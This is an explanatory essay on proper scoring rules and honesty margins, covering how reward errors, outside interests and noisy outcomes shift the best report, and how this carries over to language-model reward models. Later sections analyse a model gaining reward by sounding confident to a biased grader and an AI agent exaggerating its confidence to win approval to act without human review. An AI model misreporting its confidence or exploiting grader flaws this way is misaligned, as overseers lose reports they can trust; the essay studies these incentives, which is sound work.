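# How large a margin honesty needs when the reward model makes mistakes

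## What an honesty margin is

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecaster based on the probability the forecaster stated and what then happened. Meteorologists, statisticians and economists have used scoring rules since the mid-twentieth century to compare forecasts and to give forecasters a reason to say what they think. Similarly, when a language model is trained, a program, a person or a second model scores each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common. In both settings, someone wants an honest report and offers a reward that should be highest for honesty.

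The honesty margin is the expected reward of the honest report minus the expected reward of the best available misreport. Real rewards contain mistakes, such as when someone records an outcome wrongly, a checker passes a wrong answer, or a judge prefers a confident tone. If a mistake favors the misreport by more than the margin, misreporting earns a higher expected reward than honesty. The classical theory of scoring rules mostly establishes whether the margin is positive, but when rewards are imperfect, its size matters too.

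A belief, in what follows, is the probability or verdict an agent holds to be right, and a report is what the agent states. Honesty means that the report matches the belief. Truthfulness means saying what is so, which is a different thing. A forecaster who believes in a 70 percent chance of rain and says "70 percent" is honest even if the day stays dry, and one who privately believes 70 percent but announces certain rain is dishonest even if it pours. (Much of the literature on incentives uses "truthful" for what is, in these terms, honest.)

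### Rules that reward the true belief

Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred rewards exaggeration, even when nobody makes a mistake in the scoring. Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the example of someone who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70 percent, cloudy with 20 percent and rainy with 10 percent. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, while a forecast of certain sunshine has an expected score of 0.7. The honesty margin is the first score minus the second, or −0.16.

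A scoring rule is strictly proper when only the honest report maximises the expected score, whatever the reporter believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to 1952. If a dishonest report can tie with the honest one but never beat it, the rule is merely proper. Even a flat fee is proper, since it pays the same for every report. In Neyman's thesis, "proper" means strictly proper.

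The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic rule, or Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write p for the belief, q for the report, and x for the outcome, with x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if it doesn't. A convenient form of the rule pays

S(q, x) = 1 − (q − x)².

A forecaster with belief p expects the event with probability p, so the expected payment for reporting q is

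1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the belief, not the report. The last term is the expected score lost by reporting q instead of p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the scoring rule is strictly proper. Someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.8 expects a score of 0.78 instead of 0.79, a loss of 0.01.

Sources use different scales. Gneiting and Raftery's version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, "happens" and "doesn't happen", so the same lie loses 2(q − p)², or 0.02. Honesty still has the best expected score, because a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper when it is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it. But the margin grows with the multiplier, so it can only be compared with an error in the same units. Some other rescalings do change the incentive. Forecasters often report "skill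 scores", which divide the improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery point out that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

The other standard choice is the logarithmic rule, which pays ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Its expected loss from a misreport is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

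a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Saying "0.8" with a belief of 0.7 now costs about 0.028. Where on the scale the lie happens makes a great difference. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 costs about 0.020, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 costs about 0.169, and claiming certainty with any doubt at all costs an infinite amount. Under the Brier rule the first two lies cost 0.01 each, and even a belief of 0.7 reported as certainty costs only 0.09.

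### The convex function behind every rule

We can picture both rules by graphing G(p), the expected score of an honest forecaster whose belief is p. For the Brier rule above, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). Its graph is a shallow bowl that rises from 0.75 at p = 0.5 to 1 at p = 0 and p = 1, because better-informed forecasters expect higher scores.

Now fix a report q and let the belief vary. The report brings one sum if the event happens and another if it doesn't, and the belief only sets the weights on the two, so the expected score is a straight line in p. That line meets G at p = q, where the report is honest. If honesty is always the best policy, the line can never rise above G, so it must be the tangent to G at q. The argument also runs backwards. Any strictly convex function, meaning one that curves upward with no straight stretches, generates a strictly proper rule through its tangents:

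S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q), and S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q).

The statistician Leonard Savage published this representation in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version of it. Up to technical conditions, every strictly proper rule has this form.

The cost of a lie is then the vertical gap, at the true belief, between the curve and the tangent drawn at the report:

loss = G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q).

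Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. In the running example, the tangent at 0.8 has height 0.84 and slope 0.6, so its height at 0.7 is 0.78. The curve's height at 0.7 is 0.79, so the gap is 0.01, as found earlier.

When the report q is close to the belief p, the gap is approximately ½G″(p)(q − p)². The second derivative G″ is the curvature of G, and it determines how fast the expected score falls as the report moves away from the belief. For the Brier rule, G″ is 2 everywhere and the approximation is exact. For the logarithmic rule, G″ = 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a belief of 0.5 and about 100 at a belief of 0.99.

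The honesty margin grows with the square of the lie's size, and a result set out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) helps explain why. Every proper rule is a mixture of elementary rules, each tied to a yes-or-no decision with its own threshold ("take the umbrella if the chance of rain exceeds 30 percent"), and G″ is the weight the mixture gives to each threshold. Reporting 0.8 with a belief of 0.7 changes only the decisions whose thresholds lie between the two. A person who believes 0.7 is nearly indifferent about a decision with its threshold at 0.71, so getting it wrong adds almost no expected loss. Halving the lie halves both the number of wrong decisions and the average loss from each, so the total loss falls to a quarter.

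A rule can have more curvature everywhere than the quadratic scoring rule only if it makes larger payments. *Approaching Utopia* (Fiat, Karlin and colleagues, 2012) studies auctions in which bidders might lie about what an item is worth to them. It calls a mechanism c-strongly truthful if a lie of size d always lowers the bidder's expected utility by at least ½cd², and proves that this is equivalent to the curvature of that expected utility being at least c everywhere. It also shows that the strongest possible mechanism for a bidder whose value lies in a known range is a form of the quadratic scoring rule.

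Their argument also applies to forecasts. The slope of G at q equals S(q, 1) − S(q, 0), the difference between the two payments. If all payments lie between 0 and 1, the slope lies between −1 and 1, so it can rise by at most 2 from one end of the probability scale to the other. Curvature is the rate at which the slope rises, so its average over the scale is at most 2. The Brier rule has a curvature of 2 everywhere, and a rule with more than that around 0.5 must have less somewhere else. The limit doesn't apply to the logarithmic rule because its penalties can be arbitrarily large.

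### Small lies are nearly free

Strict properness therefore doesn't guarantee a positive honesty margin. Every misreport lowers the expected score, but the loss shrinks to zero as the misreport gets closer to the forecaster's true belief. Under the Brier rule, overstating a probability by 0.1 lowers the expected score by 0.01, and overstating it by 0.01 lowers the expected score by 0.0001. If the forecaster may state any probability, there is always a smaller misreport with a higher expected score. These scores approach the honest score, so the honesty margin over all misreports is zero.

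When only a few separate reports are allowed, a forecaster can't lie by an arbitrarily small amount. Suppose the forecaster may say only "yes" or "no" and scores 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. With a belief of 0.7, "yes" has an expected score of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, so honesty has a margin of 0.4 over the only possible lie. The graph of G is also no longer a smooth curve. *Trustworthy AI* (Wu, 2025), a thesis on scoring rules, draws the general case, in which each available choice contributes one straight line and G follows the highest line at each belief. In the yes-or-no example, G is a V with its lowest point at 0.5.

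Such a rule is not strictly proper as a way of asking for probabilities, because beliefs of 0.6 and 0.9 both lead to "yes", but the margin depends on grouping beliefs this way. The margin also varies with the belief. In the yes-or-no case it equals |2p − 1|, which is 0.1 for a belief of 0.55 and zero at even odds. A fixed margin therefore needs both separate reports and beliefs that stay away from the points where the best report changes. Allowing more reports shrinks the margin. If the forecaster must answer in tenths under the Brier rule, reporting 0.7 has a margin of 0.01 over 0.6 and 0.8 when the belief is exactly 0.7, but a margin of only 0.002 over 0.8 when the belief is 0.74.

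All these calculations assume an agent who maximises the expected score and nothing else. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project will succeed with probability 0.75 and who earns 100 times the Brier payment. The honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 whatever happens. The honesty margin over that report is 6.25 (100 × 0.25², by the formula), but an analyst who dislikes risk enough will give up the 6.25 and report 0.5 for the certain 75.

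They then ask which rules keep agents honest at every level of risk aversion within the family of preferences they study. Apart from some extra freedom for reports of complete certainty, the only such rules that provide any incentive pay one fixed sum if the outcome the agent called more likely happens and a smaller fixed sum if it doesn't. These rules again ask a yes-or-no question, which is more robust than the finely graded one but less informative.

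Experiments suggest that a rule that is proper in theory does little to guarantee honest reports from people. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) tested a rule that pays in chances of winning a prize, which is meant to make risk aversion irrelevant. When participants could see clearly how the incentives worked, more than 40 percent of reports were false, and only 15 percent of participants told the truth consistently. Honesty was most common when the experimenters withheld the numbers behind the incentives. The false reports were cautious, which the experimenters attributed to a biased perception of the incentives. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviewed many such tests and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports. These error rates don't transfer to a language model in training,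 but they show that a proof of strict properness applies only to agents that fit its assumptions.

### Two ways an error uses up the margin

An error in the reward does harm only if it varies with the report. If a judge adds 0.3 to every score, the margin stays the same because honest and dishonest reports gain equally. Errors that vary with the report come in two kinds, which affect the margin differently.

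Suppose first that a judge scores forecasts by the Brier rule but has a steady tilt toward confidence, adding a bonus of 0.1 per unit of stated probability. The forecaster now maximises −(q − p)² + 0.1q, and the best report is q = p + 0.05. A forecaster who believes 0.7 therefore reports 0.75, which gains 0.005 in bonus and loses 0.0025 in accuracy. In general, a tilt of size b moves the report by about b/G″, where G″ is the curvature of the scoring rule. The logarithmic rule has greater curvature, so under the same tilt this forecaster would report about 0.72.

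Even a tiny bonus for tilting a report in one direction moves the report away from the truth. A small step away from the truth gains reward in proportion to the step and loses reward in proportion to the step's square, so a small enough step always raises the total reward. The size of the shift is proportional to the bonus, so a bonus a tenth as large moves the report a tenth as far.

The other kind of error has no particular shape. Suppose the expected reward for each report may be wrong by up to 0.01 in either direction, and nobody knows which reports gain and which lose. In the worst case, the honest report loses 0.01 and some lie gains 0.01, which shifts the difference between them by 0.02. The lie can then have a higher expected reward than the honest report whenever (q − p)² is below 0.02, so when it differs from the belief by less than √0.02, or about 0.14. Someone with a belief of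 0.7 could report anything between 0.56 and 0.84. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) derived the general bound for experts with a stake of uncertain size in the decision their forecast will inform. If the error is at most δ and the curvature is at least m, the bound is √(4δ/m).

The confidence bonus can be worth as much as 0.1 across the whole scale, ten times the limit on the jagged error, yet it moves the report about a third as far. This is because the distortion from a smooth error depends on its slope near the truth, whereas the worst distortion from a jagged error grows with the square root of its height. Cutting that worst distortion from 0.14 to 0.014 therefore requires an error a hundred times smaller.

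With a yes-or-no verdict, the same 0.01 error, of no particular shape, has no effect unless the belief is between 0.49 and 0.51, where the error can close the gap between the two answers.

### From scoring rules to reward models

In language model training, the reward model takes the place of the scoring rule. The term covers any model, program or judge that scores a language model's outputs during training, such as a network fitted to human preferences, a script that compares an answer with a key, or another language model with a list of criteria. Wu suggests treating the language model as a rational agent facing this reward, and asks whether ideas from honest elicitation could make reward models harder to exploit.

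Many graders only accept or reject outputs. Their false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs they accept, and their false negative rate is the share of right outputs they reject. Youden's index, J, is 1 minus the sum of these rates, so a perfect grader has J = 1 and a useless one has J = 0. If acceptance earns a reward of 1, J is also the difference between the average rewards for right and wrong outputs. For example, if a grader accepts 10 percent of wrong outputs and rejects 20 percent of right ones, right outputs earn 0.8 on average, wrong ones earn 0.1, and J = 0.7. The margin of 0.4 for a belief of 0.7 in the yes-or-no case is then multiplied by J and falls to 0.28, which still favors honesty.

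That calculation assumes random error, meaning the error rate depends only on whether the output is correct. Patterned error also depends on some other feature of the output, which a model can learn to produce or avoid. Suppose the grader accepts 10 percent of wrong answers in plain wording but 50 percent of wrong answers in confident wording. A model then gains 0.4 per wrong answer, on average, by sounding confident. A single average false positive rate would not show this gain.

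How much a given margin affects training depends partly on the training method. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to the same question, compares each answer's score with the group average, and makes the better-than-average answers more likely. An error that raises every score in the group equally therefore cancels out. Many versions also divide by the spread of scores within the group, so a developer gains nothing by multiplying every reward by ten to enlarge the margin.

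A KL penalty, with strength β, lowers the reward in proportion to the KL divergence between the trained model and a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. At the optimum, a reward advantage of m for one output over another multiplies the reference model's odds of the first over the second by e^(m/β). With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.01 raises the odds of the honest report by about a tenth, and a margin of 0.4 raises them more than fiftyfold. A very small margin may therefore be positive and free of error but leave the model about as honest as it was at the start.

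Training can also reward truthfulness over honesty, whereas a human forecaster's private calculation does not. The forecaster calculates an expected score from a belief, but training averages rewards over what actually happened, or what the grader took to have happened, regardless of the model's belief. Suppose a model's belief, however measured, is 0.7 for a class of events that happen half the time. Under a perfect Brier reward, the honest report of 0.7 falls short of the best possible score by 0.04 on average, while a dishonest report of 0.6 falls short by only 0.01 because it is closer to the actual frequency. Training might correct both the belief and the report, or only the report, and the reward would be the same either way.

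## A forecaster with an outside interest of unknown size

Errors in a reward sometimes come from the forecaster, who may care what others do with the forecast. A manager who predicts demand for a product may want the research budget that a high prediction would bring. Boutilier modelled this with a principal, who asks for a forecast and acts on it, and an expert, who has a stake in the action.

In Boutilier's running example, a mayor must hold a ceremony in either the town park or a banquet hall, and will choose the hall if rain is likely enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the ceremony is held there. He gives no figures, so suppose that the mayor books the hall when the reported chance of rain is at least 0.4, that the forecaster earns $1,000 times her Brier score, and that the kickback is worth $40. A forecaster who believes 0.3 loses $10 by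 reporting 0.4 (1,000 × 0.1²) and gains $40. Lying pays whenever her belief is less than 0.2 below the threshold, so a report of 0.4 could come from any belief between 0.2 and 0.4.

### Charging for the decision

Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule that pays the expert a proper score minus whatever the resulting decision is worth to her. Here the mayor would pay the Brier amount, minus $40 if the ceremony goes to the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback and leaves the forecaster with only the Brier payment, so she again does best by reporting honestly.

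He also proved that every compensation rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. The expert responds to her total income, so that total must be a proper scoring rule, derived from some convex function G. The payment is that total minus her outside benefit. The expert doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, because the mayor can publish the score and promise to deduct the value of whichever venue wins. Hiding the threshold without making the deduction would weaken the temptation to lie but not remove it.

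An expert who expects to lose money from the deduction may refuse to take part. Boutilier's stricter condition for participation guarantees her at least what she would get if the principal took her favorite decision. The cheapest rule that meets this condition pays her the difference between what she would get from her favorite decision and what she gets from the actual one. But this rule isn't strictly proper, because her total income is the same for every report within a range of beliefs that share a favorite decision. Honesty therefore has no margin over many possible lies.

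### When the principal knows the interest only roughly

Suppose the mayor knows only that the kickback is worth between $30 and $50. Boutilier calls a principal δ-certain if the value of each decision to the expert, under each outcome, lies in a known interval no wider than δ. With $1,000 as one unit, the mayor has δ = 0.02. The principal picks an estimate from each interval and deducts it.

The expert's total income is now a proper score plus the mistake in the deduction, which is at most δ in either direction. In the worst case, the principal deducts δ too little for the decision that follows a lie and δ too much for the decision that follows the truth. That moves the comparison by 2δ in favor of the lie. The proper score never favors a lie, so the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting.

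A uniform rule, which takes its estimate from the same relative position in every interval, halves the maximum gain from lying. If it always uses the lower end, for example, every mistake lies between 0 and δ. Any two mistakes then differ by at most δ, so the gain from lying is also at most δ.

However, a forecaster who gains little from lying may still tell a large lie. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about forecasting contests. An organizer could shrink everyone's gain from lying by usually picking the winner at random, but the most profitable lie would be as large as before. The paper therefore requires that any report farther than a set distance from the forecaster's belief do worse than another available report, whatever the rivals do. In one contest it analyzes, the chance of winning is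 proportional to e raised to η times the forecaster's total Brier score. If η is below ¼, every report that no other report beats in this way is within 4η of the belief.

Boutilier's limit on distance, the √(4δ/m) given earlier, follows from the limit on the gain. If the curvature is at least m everywhere, a lie of size d lowers the forecaster's score by at least ½md², so the forecaster can benefit from it only if ½md² is at most 2δ. A uniform rule replaces 2δ with δ, which lowers the limit to √(2δ/m).

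The Brier rule has curvature m = 2. With δ = 0.02, the largest possible lie is therefore 0.20, or 0.14 under a uniform rule. The logarithmic rule's curvature is never below 4, so the corresponding limits are 0.14 and 0.10.

Suppose the mayor deducts $30 but the kickback is worth $50, which leaves the forecaster with an interest of $20 in the hall. She gets the same $20 for any report of 0.4 or more, so she has no reason to exaggerate beyond 0.4 or to exaggerate without reaching it. She reports 0.4 if her belief is less than √0.02 below it, which means between about 0.26 and 0.4, and is otherwise honest. If the mayor instead deducts $50 for a $30 kickback, a forecaster with a belief between 0.40 and 0.54 reports just under 0.4 to avoid a net charge of $20. If the kickback is worth between $30 and $50, deducting $40 leaves an error of at most $10 and limits the lie to 0.10.

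With the logarithmic rule and the same leftover $20, she lies only if her belief is above about 0.30. If the threshold were 0.95, she would lie under that rule only if her belief were above about 0.90, because the rule's curvature is so high near certainty. Under the Brier rule, the range of beliefs at which she lies would still be 0.14 wide.

These lies cost the mayor less than their size suggests. Suppose a wet ceremony in the park costs the town $6,000 more than the hall would have, and a dry one saves $4,000. The venues are then equally good when the probability of rain is 0.4, and the gap between them grows by $100 for each percentage point away from that. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.26 but gets the hall booked, she costs the town $1,400. If her beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss per forecast is only $100, because most beliefs lead to no lie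 and many of those that do are close to 0.4.

### Putting a kink at the threshold

Boutilier has a second bound without the square root. If lying by d always lost the forecaster at least md, then a profitable lie could be no larger than 2δ/m, or δ/m under a uniform rule. (Here m is a loss per unit of probability instead of a curvature.) This bound is much better when the error δ is small, because making δ a hundred times smaller makes the largest possible lie a hundred times smaller instead of ten.

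Boutilier described the uniform version as challenging to design, but no rule on a continuous scale of probabilities can make the loss from a lie proportional to the size of the lie everywhere. Where G is differentiable, the loss shrinks faster than the lie does, so a proportional loss requires a point where the slope of G jumps. Because G is convex, its slope never falls and can jump at only countably many points. G is therefore differentiable at almost every probability.

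A lie hurts the town only if it changes the venue, so the mayor can put a kink in G at the threshold, 0.4, and leave the rest of the scale alone. If the slope of G jumps by J there, a forecaster whose belief is x below the threshold expects to lose at least Jx by reporting a probability above it.

In the extreme version, the payment depends only on the weather and on which side of 0.4 the forecaster's report falls. She gets $1,000 if she reported 0.4 or more and it rains, $667 if she reported less and it stays dry, and nothing otherwise. If she believes the chance of rain is exactly 0.4, she expects $400 either way. The slope of G jumps by 5/3 at that threshold, so a leftover interest of $20 can move her report to the wrong side only if her belief is within 0.012 of it.

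This rule pays the same for a report of 0.41 as for 0.95, so it is not strictly proper. The mayor can restore strict properness by paying the average of this rule's payment and the Brier rule's. The table shows the results for a leftover interest of $20 in the hall.

| Scoring rule | Beliefs that lead to a false report of 0.4 | Largest loss to the town |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.259 to 0.4 | about $1,400 |
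| Logarithmic | 0.304 to 0.4 | about $960 |
| Two-report rule | 0.388 to 0.4 | $120 |
| Half Brier, half two-report | 0.376 to 0.4 | about $240 |

Boutilier's general theorem gives the margin needed to keep a principal's loss within a chosen limit. Suppose the town will accept a loss of up to $500, which corresponds to a belief 0.05 away from the threshold. If the forecaster's belief is farther away than that, reporting across the threshold must reduce the expected payment by at least 2δ, or 0.04, so the rule needs a margin of 0.8 per unit of probability near 0.4. With several thresholds, the margin should be largest where a wrong decision would do the most damage. Boutilier suggests fitting G numerically to balance the possible loss against the expected payment, but leaves the practical design to later work. The principal must also know where the thresholds are, which is easy for a mayor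 but harder for someone who publishes a forecast for strangers to use.

### Side payoffs that rise with the report

The leftover interest in the mayor's case jumps at 0.4 and is flat on either side. Other interests rise gradually with the report, for example when a more confident consultant gets a larger share of the work. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider a side payoff h(q) with weight γ, added to a smooth, strictly proper score. If h has a nonzero slope at the honest report, then, as with the judge who tilts toward confidence, some small misreport has a higher expected total than honesty, however small γ is.

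They credit this part of their work to Boutilier and others. The result is consistent with Boutilier's bounds, which limit how far the report can stray, because it rules out only a distance of exactly zero. For a small weight γ, the shift is again the tilt divided by the curvature, γh′(p)/G″(p), and the score lost is about γ²h′(p)²/(2G″(p)).

The result also requires the leftover interest to have a nonzero slope at the honest report. The mayor's leftover interest is flat around 0.1, so a forecaster who believes 0.1 stays exactly honest until that interest exceeds $90 (1,000 × 0.3²).

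Boutilier suggests that a principal who randomizes between decisions, so that the expert's outside benefit varies smoothly with her report, could get fully honest forecasts from a score with enough curvature. This looks wrong, because more curvature would shrink the misreport but couldn't eliminate it as long as the remaining outside benefit still changes with her report.

A kinked score can keep a small outside interest from changing the report, as Lovén and Tarkoma point out. Their example is a marketplace operator who loses reputation in proportion to the distance between the bids received and the bids acted on. A side payoff with a gentler slope than that penalty has no effect. However, this score compares the report directly with the truth, whereas a forecaster's belief is private. A score that depends only on whether it rained can't reproduce the penalty. Even with a kink in G exactly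 at her belief, the loss from a report just beyond it shrinks faster than the report's distance from her belief.

The new part of their paper is about a principal who knows all this and accounts for it in the design. An AI agent reports its confidence that an action will succeed, and an overseer decides whether to let it act without human review. The agent's reward gives weight β to accuracy and γ to approval. In their running example, approval is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 0.4, accuracy is scored by the Brier rule, and γ/β = 0.09. An agent will therefore exaggerate by up to 0.3 to get approval. If the overseer approved every report of at least 0.4, an agent that believed the chance of success was only 0.1 could still get approval.

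Raising the approval threshold to 0.7 lets the overseer approve the right agents and no others, because an agent finds it worthwhile to report at least 0.7 exactly when its belief is above 0.4. But every agent with a belief between 0.4 and 0.7 then falsely reports 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this is unavoidable when the overseer controls only the approval rule. No rule whose approval probability is a straight-line function of the report can sort the agents correctly, and every rule that does sort them correctly causes these misreports. The probability of approval can rise gradually instead of jumping at 0.7, provided it rises steeply enough as the report approaches 0.7.

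The bar is right only if the overseer's estimate of γ/β is right. If the true ratio is 0.04, agents will exaggerate by only 0.2, and the overseer wrongly refuses those with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.5. If it is 0.16, the overseer wrongly approves those with beliefs between 0.3 and 0.4. The false reports are also harmless only while nobody else relies on them. Lovén and Tarkoma mention a clinician who reads an inflated triage score, and a pool of forecasts that share the same inflation, which averaging doesn't remove. Charging the agent γ for each approval, which is Boutilier's deduction again, would restore honest reports. But Lovén and Tarkoma note that an agent with no budget and a reward already set by its training has no way to pay.

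### Making the score larger

A principal can also multiply the whole score. If the mayor quadruples every payment, the leftover $20 is worth a quarter as much relative to the score, and the largest lie under the Brier rule falls from 0.14 to 0.07. In general, multiplying the score by k divides the largest lie by √k when the outside interest is a step, and by about k when it is a small, smooth tilt. Scaling works because the outside interest stays the same size. It doesn't help against wrongly recorded outcomes, because their effect grows with the score.

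The larger payments cost money. The mayor can subtract a constant $750 from the original Brier payment, so that an honest forecaster who believes 0.5 expects nothing. If beliefs are evenly spread, the average payment is then about $83, before any deduction for the kickback, and the average loss from a bad venue is $100. Quadrupling the score cuts that loss to $25 but raises the average payment to $333, so the mayor spends $250 more to save $75. A two-report rule at a third of its original size, with its own constant subtracted, costs about $78 on average and leaves an average loss of about $6.50. If the venue is all that matters, the mayor does much better by concentrating the incentive at the threshold than by paying more everywhere. Larger stakes also expose the forecaster to more risk, and a risk-averse forecaster may hedge.

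In training, a developer can do the equivalent of enlarging the score by giving accuracy more weight. In Lovén and Tarkoma's example, cutting γ/β from 0.09 to 0.0225 would lower the right approval bar from 0.7 to 0.55 and halve the largest exaggeration. The same agents would still be approved.

### Paying for precision

An expert can report her belief honestly and still be of little use if she hasn't investigated. The curvature of G also affects her incentive to investigate, because the score lost through ignorance follows the same formula as the score lost through lying. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) study an expert who must predict a coin flip. The coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Before predicting, she can flip the coin as many times as she likes, at a cost of c per flip. Her pay then depends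 on her prediction and how the final flip lands.

Doubling a score obviously encourages more flips, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. Neyman and colleagues adjust each rule so that an expert who knows nothing expects zero and one who knows the coin's bias perfectly earns 1 on average. After n flips of a coin with bias p, one more flip raises the expected score by about p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2n²). The expert stops when this falls to c, so at

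n ≈ √(p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2c)).

The typical error of an estimate from n flips is √(p(1 − p)/n). Substituting for n gives an error proportional to (c·p(1 − p)/G″(p))^¼. Averaging over all possible coins leads to their incentivization index,

Ind = ∫₀¹ (x(1 − x)/G″(x))^¼ dx,

and they prove that, as flips become cheap, the expert's average error approaches about 0.95 × c^¼ × Ind. A lower index is better. The logarithmic rule scores 0.260, the Brier rule 0.279, and the spherical rule, another standard choice, 0.296. The best possible rule scores 0.253. If each flip costs a ten-thousandth of a perfect expert's average pay, the average error is about 0.025 under the logarithmic rule and 0.026 under the Brier rule.

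Strictly proper rules differ in how well they reward precision, though the usual ones don't differ by much. The ranking also depends on how much we mind large errors. The Brier rule is about 10 percent worse than the best rule if we judge by the average error, but it is almost optimal if we judge by the sixteenth power of the error, which gives rare large errors much more weight. The average error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the payment, so halving it takes sixteen times the payment, whereas halving the forecaster's largest lie takes only four times.

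The two-report rule does badly by this standard. Its G has no curvature away from the threshold, so an expert who is confident which side of 0.4 the probability is on has no reason to flip the coin again. The half-and-half rule keeps half of the Brier rule's curvature there, so by the fourth-root relation its errors are about 19 percent larger than the Brier rule's, but the largest lie that could change the mayor's decision falls from 0.14 to 0.024.

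## Forecasts scored against noisy outcomes

A tornado can cross empty farmland without anyone reporting it, and a spotter can report a tornado that never touched down. Whoever pays a tornado forecaster has only these reports to go by, so errors in them change which forecast pays best, even if the payment follows a strictly proper scoring rule and the forecaster has no outside interest.

### The report that pays best

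Let e₀ be the chance that the record shows a tornado when there was none, and e₁ the chance that it shows none when there was one. Suppose for now that both rates are the same for every forecast. A forecaster who believes in a tornado with probability p expects the record to show one with probability

p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀ = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)p.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they assign to the event being scored. Here that event is a record showing that the outcome happened, and the record can be wrong. Suppose a forecaster believes the outcome has probability p = 0.8. If the outcome doesn't happen, the record shows that it did with probability e₀ = 0.1, and if it does happen, the record misses it with probability e₁ = 0.2. The best report is then e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)p = 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66. Under the Brier rule,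 taken as 1 minus the squared error, the expected score is 0.756 for reporting 0.8 and 0.776 for reporting 0.66, so honesty has a margin of about −0.02.

The multiplier 1 − e₀ − e₁ is Youden's index, J, for the recorded outcome. Here J = 0.7, and the best reports all lie between 0.1 and 0.8. Only a forecaster whose belief is e₀/(e₀ + e₁), or one third, does best by reporting it. A forecaster with a higher belief does best by understating it, and one with a lower belief does best by overstating it.

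Larger rewards don't help, because they increase the advantage of reporting 0.66 in the same proportion. Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule doesn't help either, because 0.66 is the best report under all of them.

The shift is predictable, so if the forecaster and the principal both know the error rates, the principal can work backwards from 0.66 to (0.66 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.8. But anyone who takes 0.66 to be the chance of a tornado will underestimate the danger.

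The noise affects a yes-or-no question less. "Yes" has the higher expected reward when the chance of a recorded tornado is above 0.5, which requires a belief above 0.57. The noise therefore reverses the best answer only for beliefs between 0.5 and 0.57. If the two error rates were equal and below one half, the noise would shrink the margin but reverse no answers.

### What an honest forecaster loses

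The same problem affects anyone who ranks forecasters by their scores. Ferro (2017) pointed out in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* that proper scores favor good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth, and can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. If the true chance of a tornado is 0.8 but the chance that one is recorded is 0.66, a forecaster who always says 0.6 will outscore one who says 0.8, because 0.6 is closer to 0.66. Changes in the quality of the observations can also hide changes in the quality of the forecasts.

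Strictly proper rules agree on the best report but differ in how much they penalize the honest one. High curvature, which helped against a kickback, is a disadvantage here. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 0.1 percent chance, and the record flips 2 percent of outcomes. Her best report is about 2.1 percent. Compared with that report, the honest one loses 0.0004 under the Brier rule and 0.044 under the logarithmic rule, about a hundred times as much.

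Tests of language models as forecasters have this problem too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the prediction platform Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and cites an error rate of 1 to 5 percent for a method that settles questions automatically with an AI search service. In the paper's worked example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster clamps her reports to the range from t to 1 − t. If the record flips a share η of outcomes, the logarithmic score is best with t = 2η/(1 + 2η).

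With 5 percent of outcomes flipped, the floor is about 0.09, and clamping cuts the average loss from 0.550 to 0.545. Adjusting every report by the formula above would cut it to 0.543. Simply avoiding extreme forecasts therefore gets about two-thirds of the available gain.

The continuous ranked probability score is a common alternative to the logarithmic score for forecasts of a quantity such as economic growth. It adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the outcome be below x?" over every value of x. *Scaling and measurement error sensitivity of scoring rules for distribution forecasts* (Kleen, 2024) shows that gross measurement error affects rankings by this score less than rankings by the logarithmic score, which fits the rare-event example.

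Some noise leaves the comparison between forecasts intact. Suppose two forecasters each state one number, a or b, for expected growth, and the published figure y is noisy but right on average given what anyone knew beforehand. The difference between their squared errors is

(y − a)² − (y − b)² = a² − b² − 2(a − b)y.

Only y appears here, not y², so the expected difference depends only on the average of y, which the noise doesn't change. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021) prove in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* that such noise leaves expected score differences unchanged only under the Bregman losses, the family behind proper scoring rules. These losses work for forecasts of averages but not of medians, so Hoga and Dimitriadis warn against comparing forecasts of inflation or growth by absolute error.

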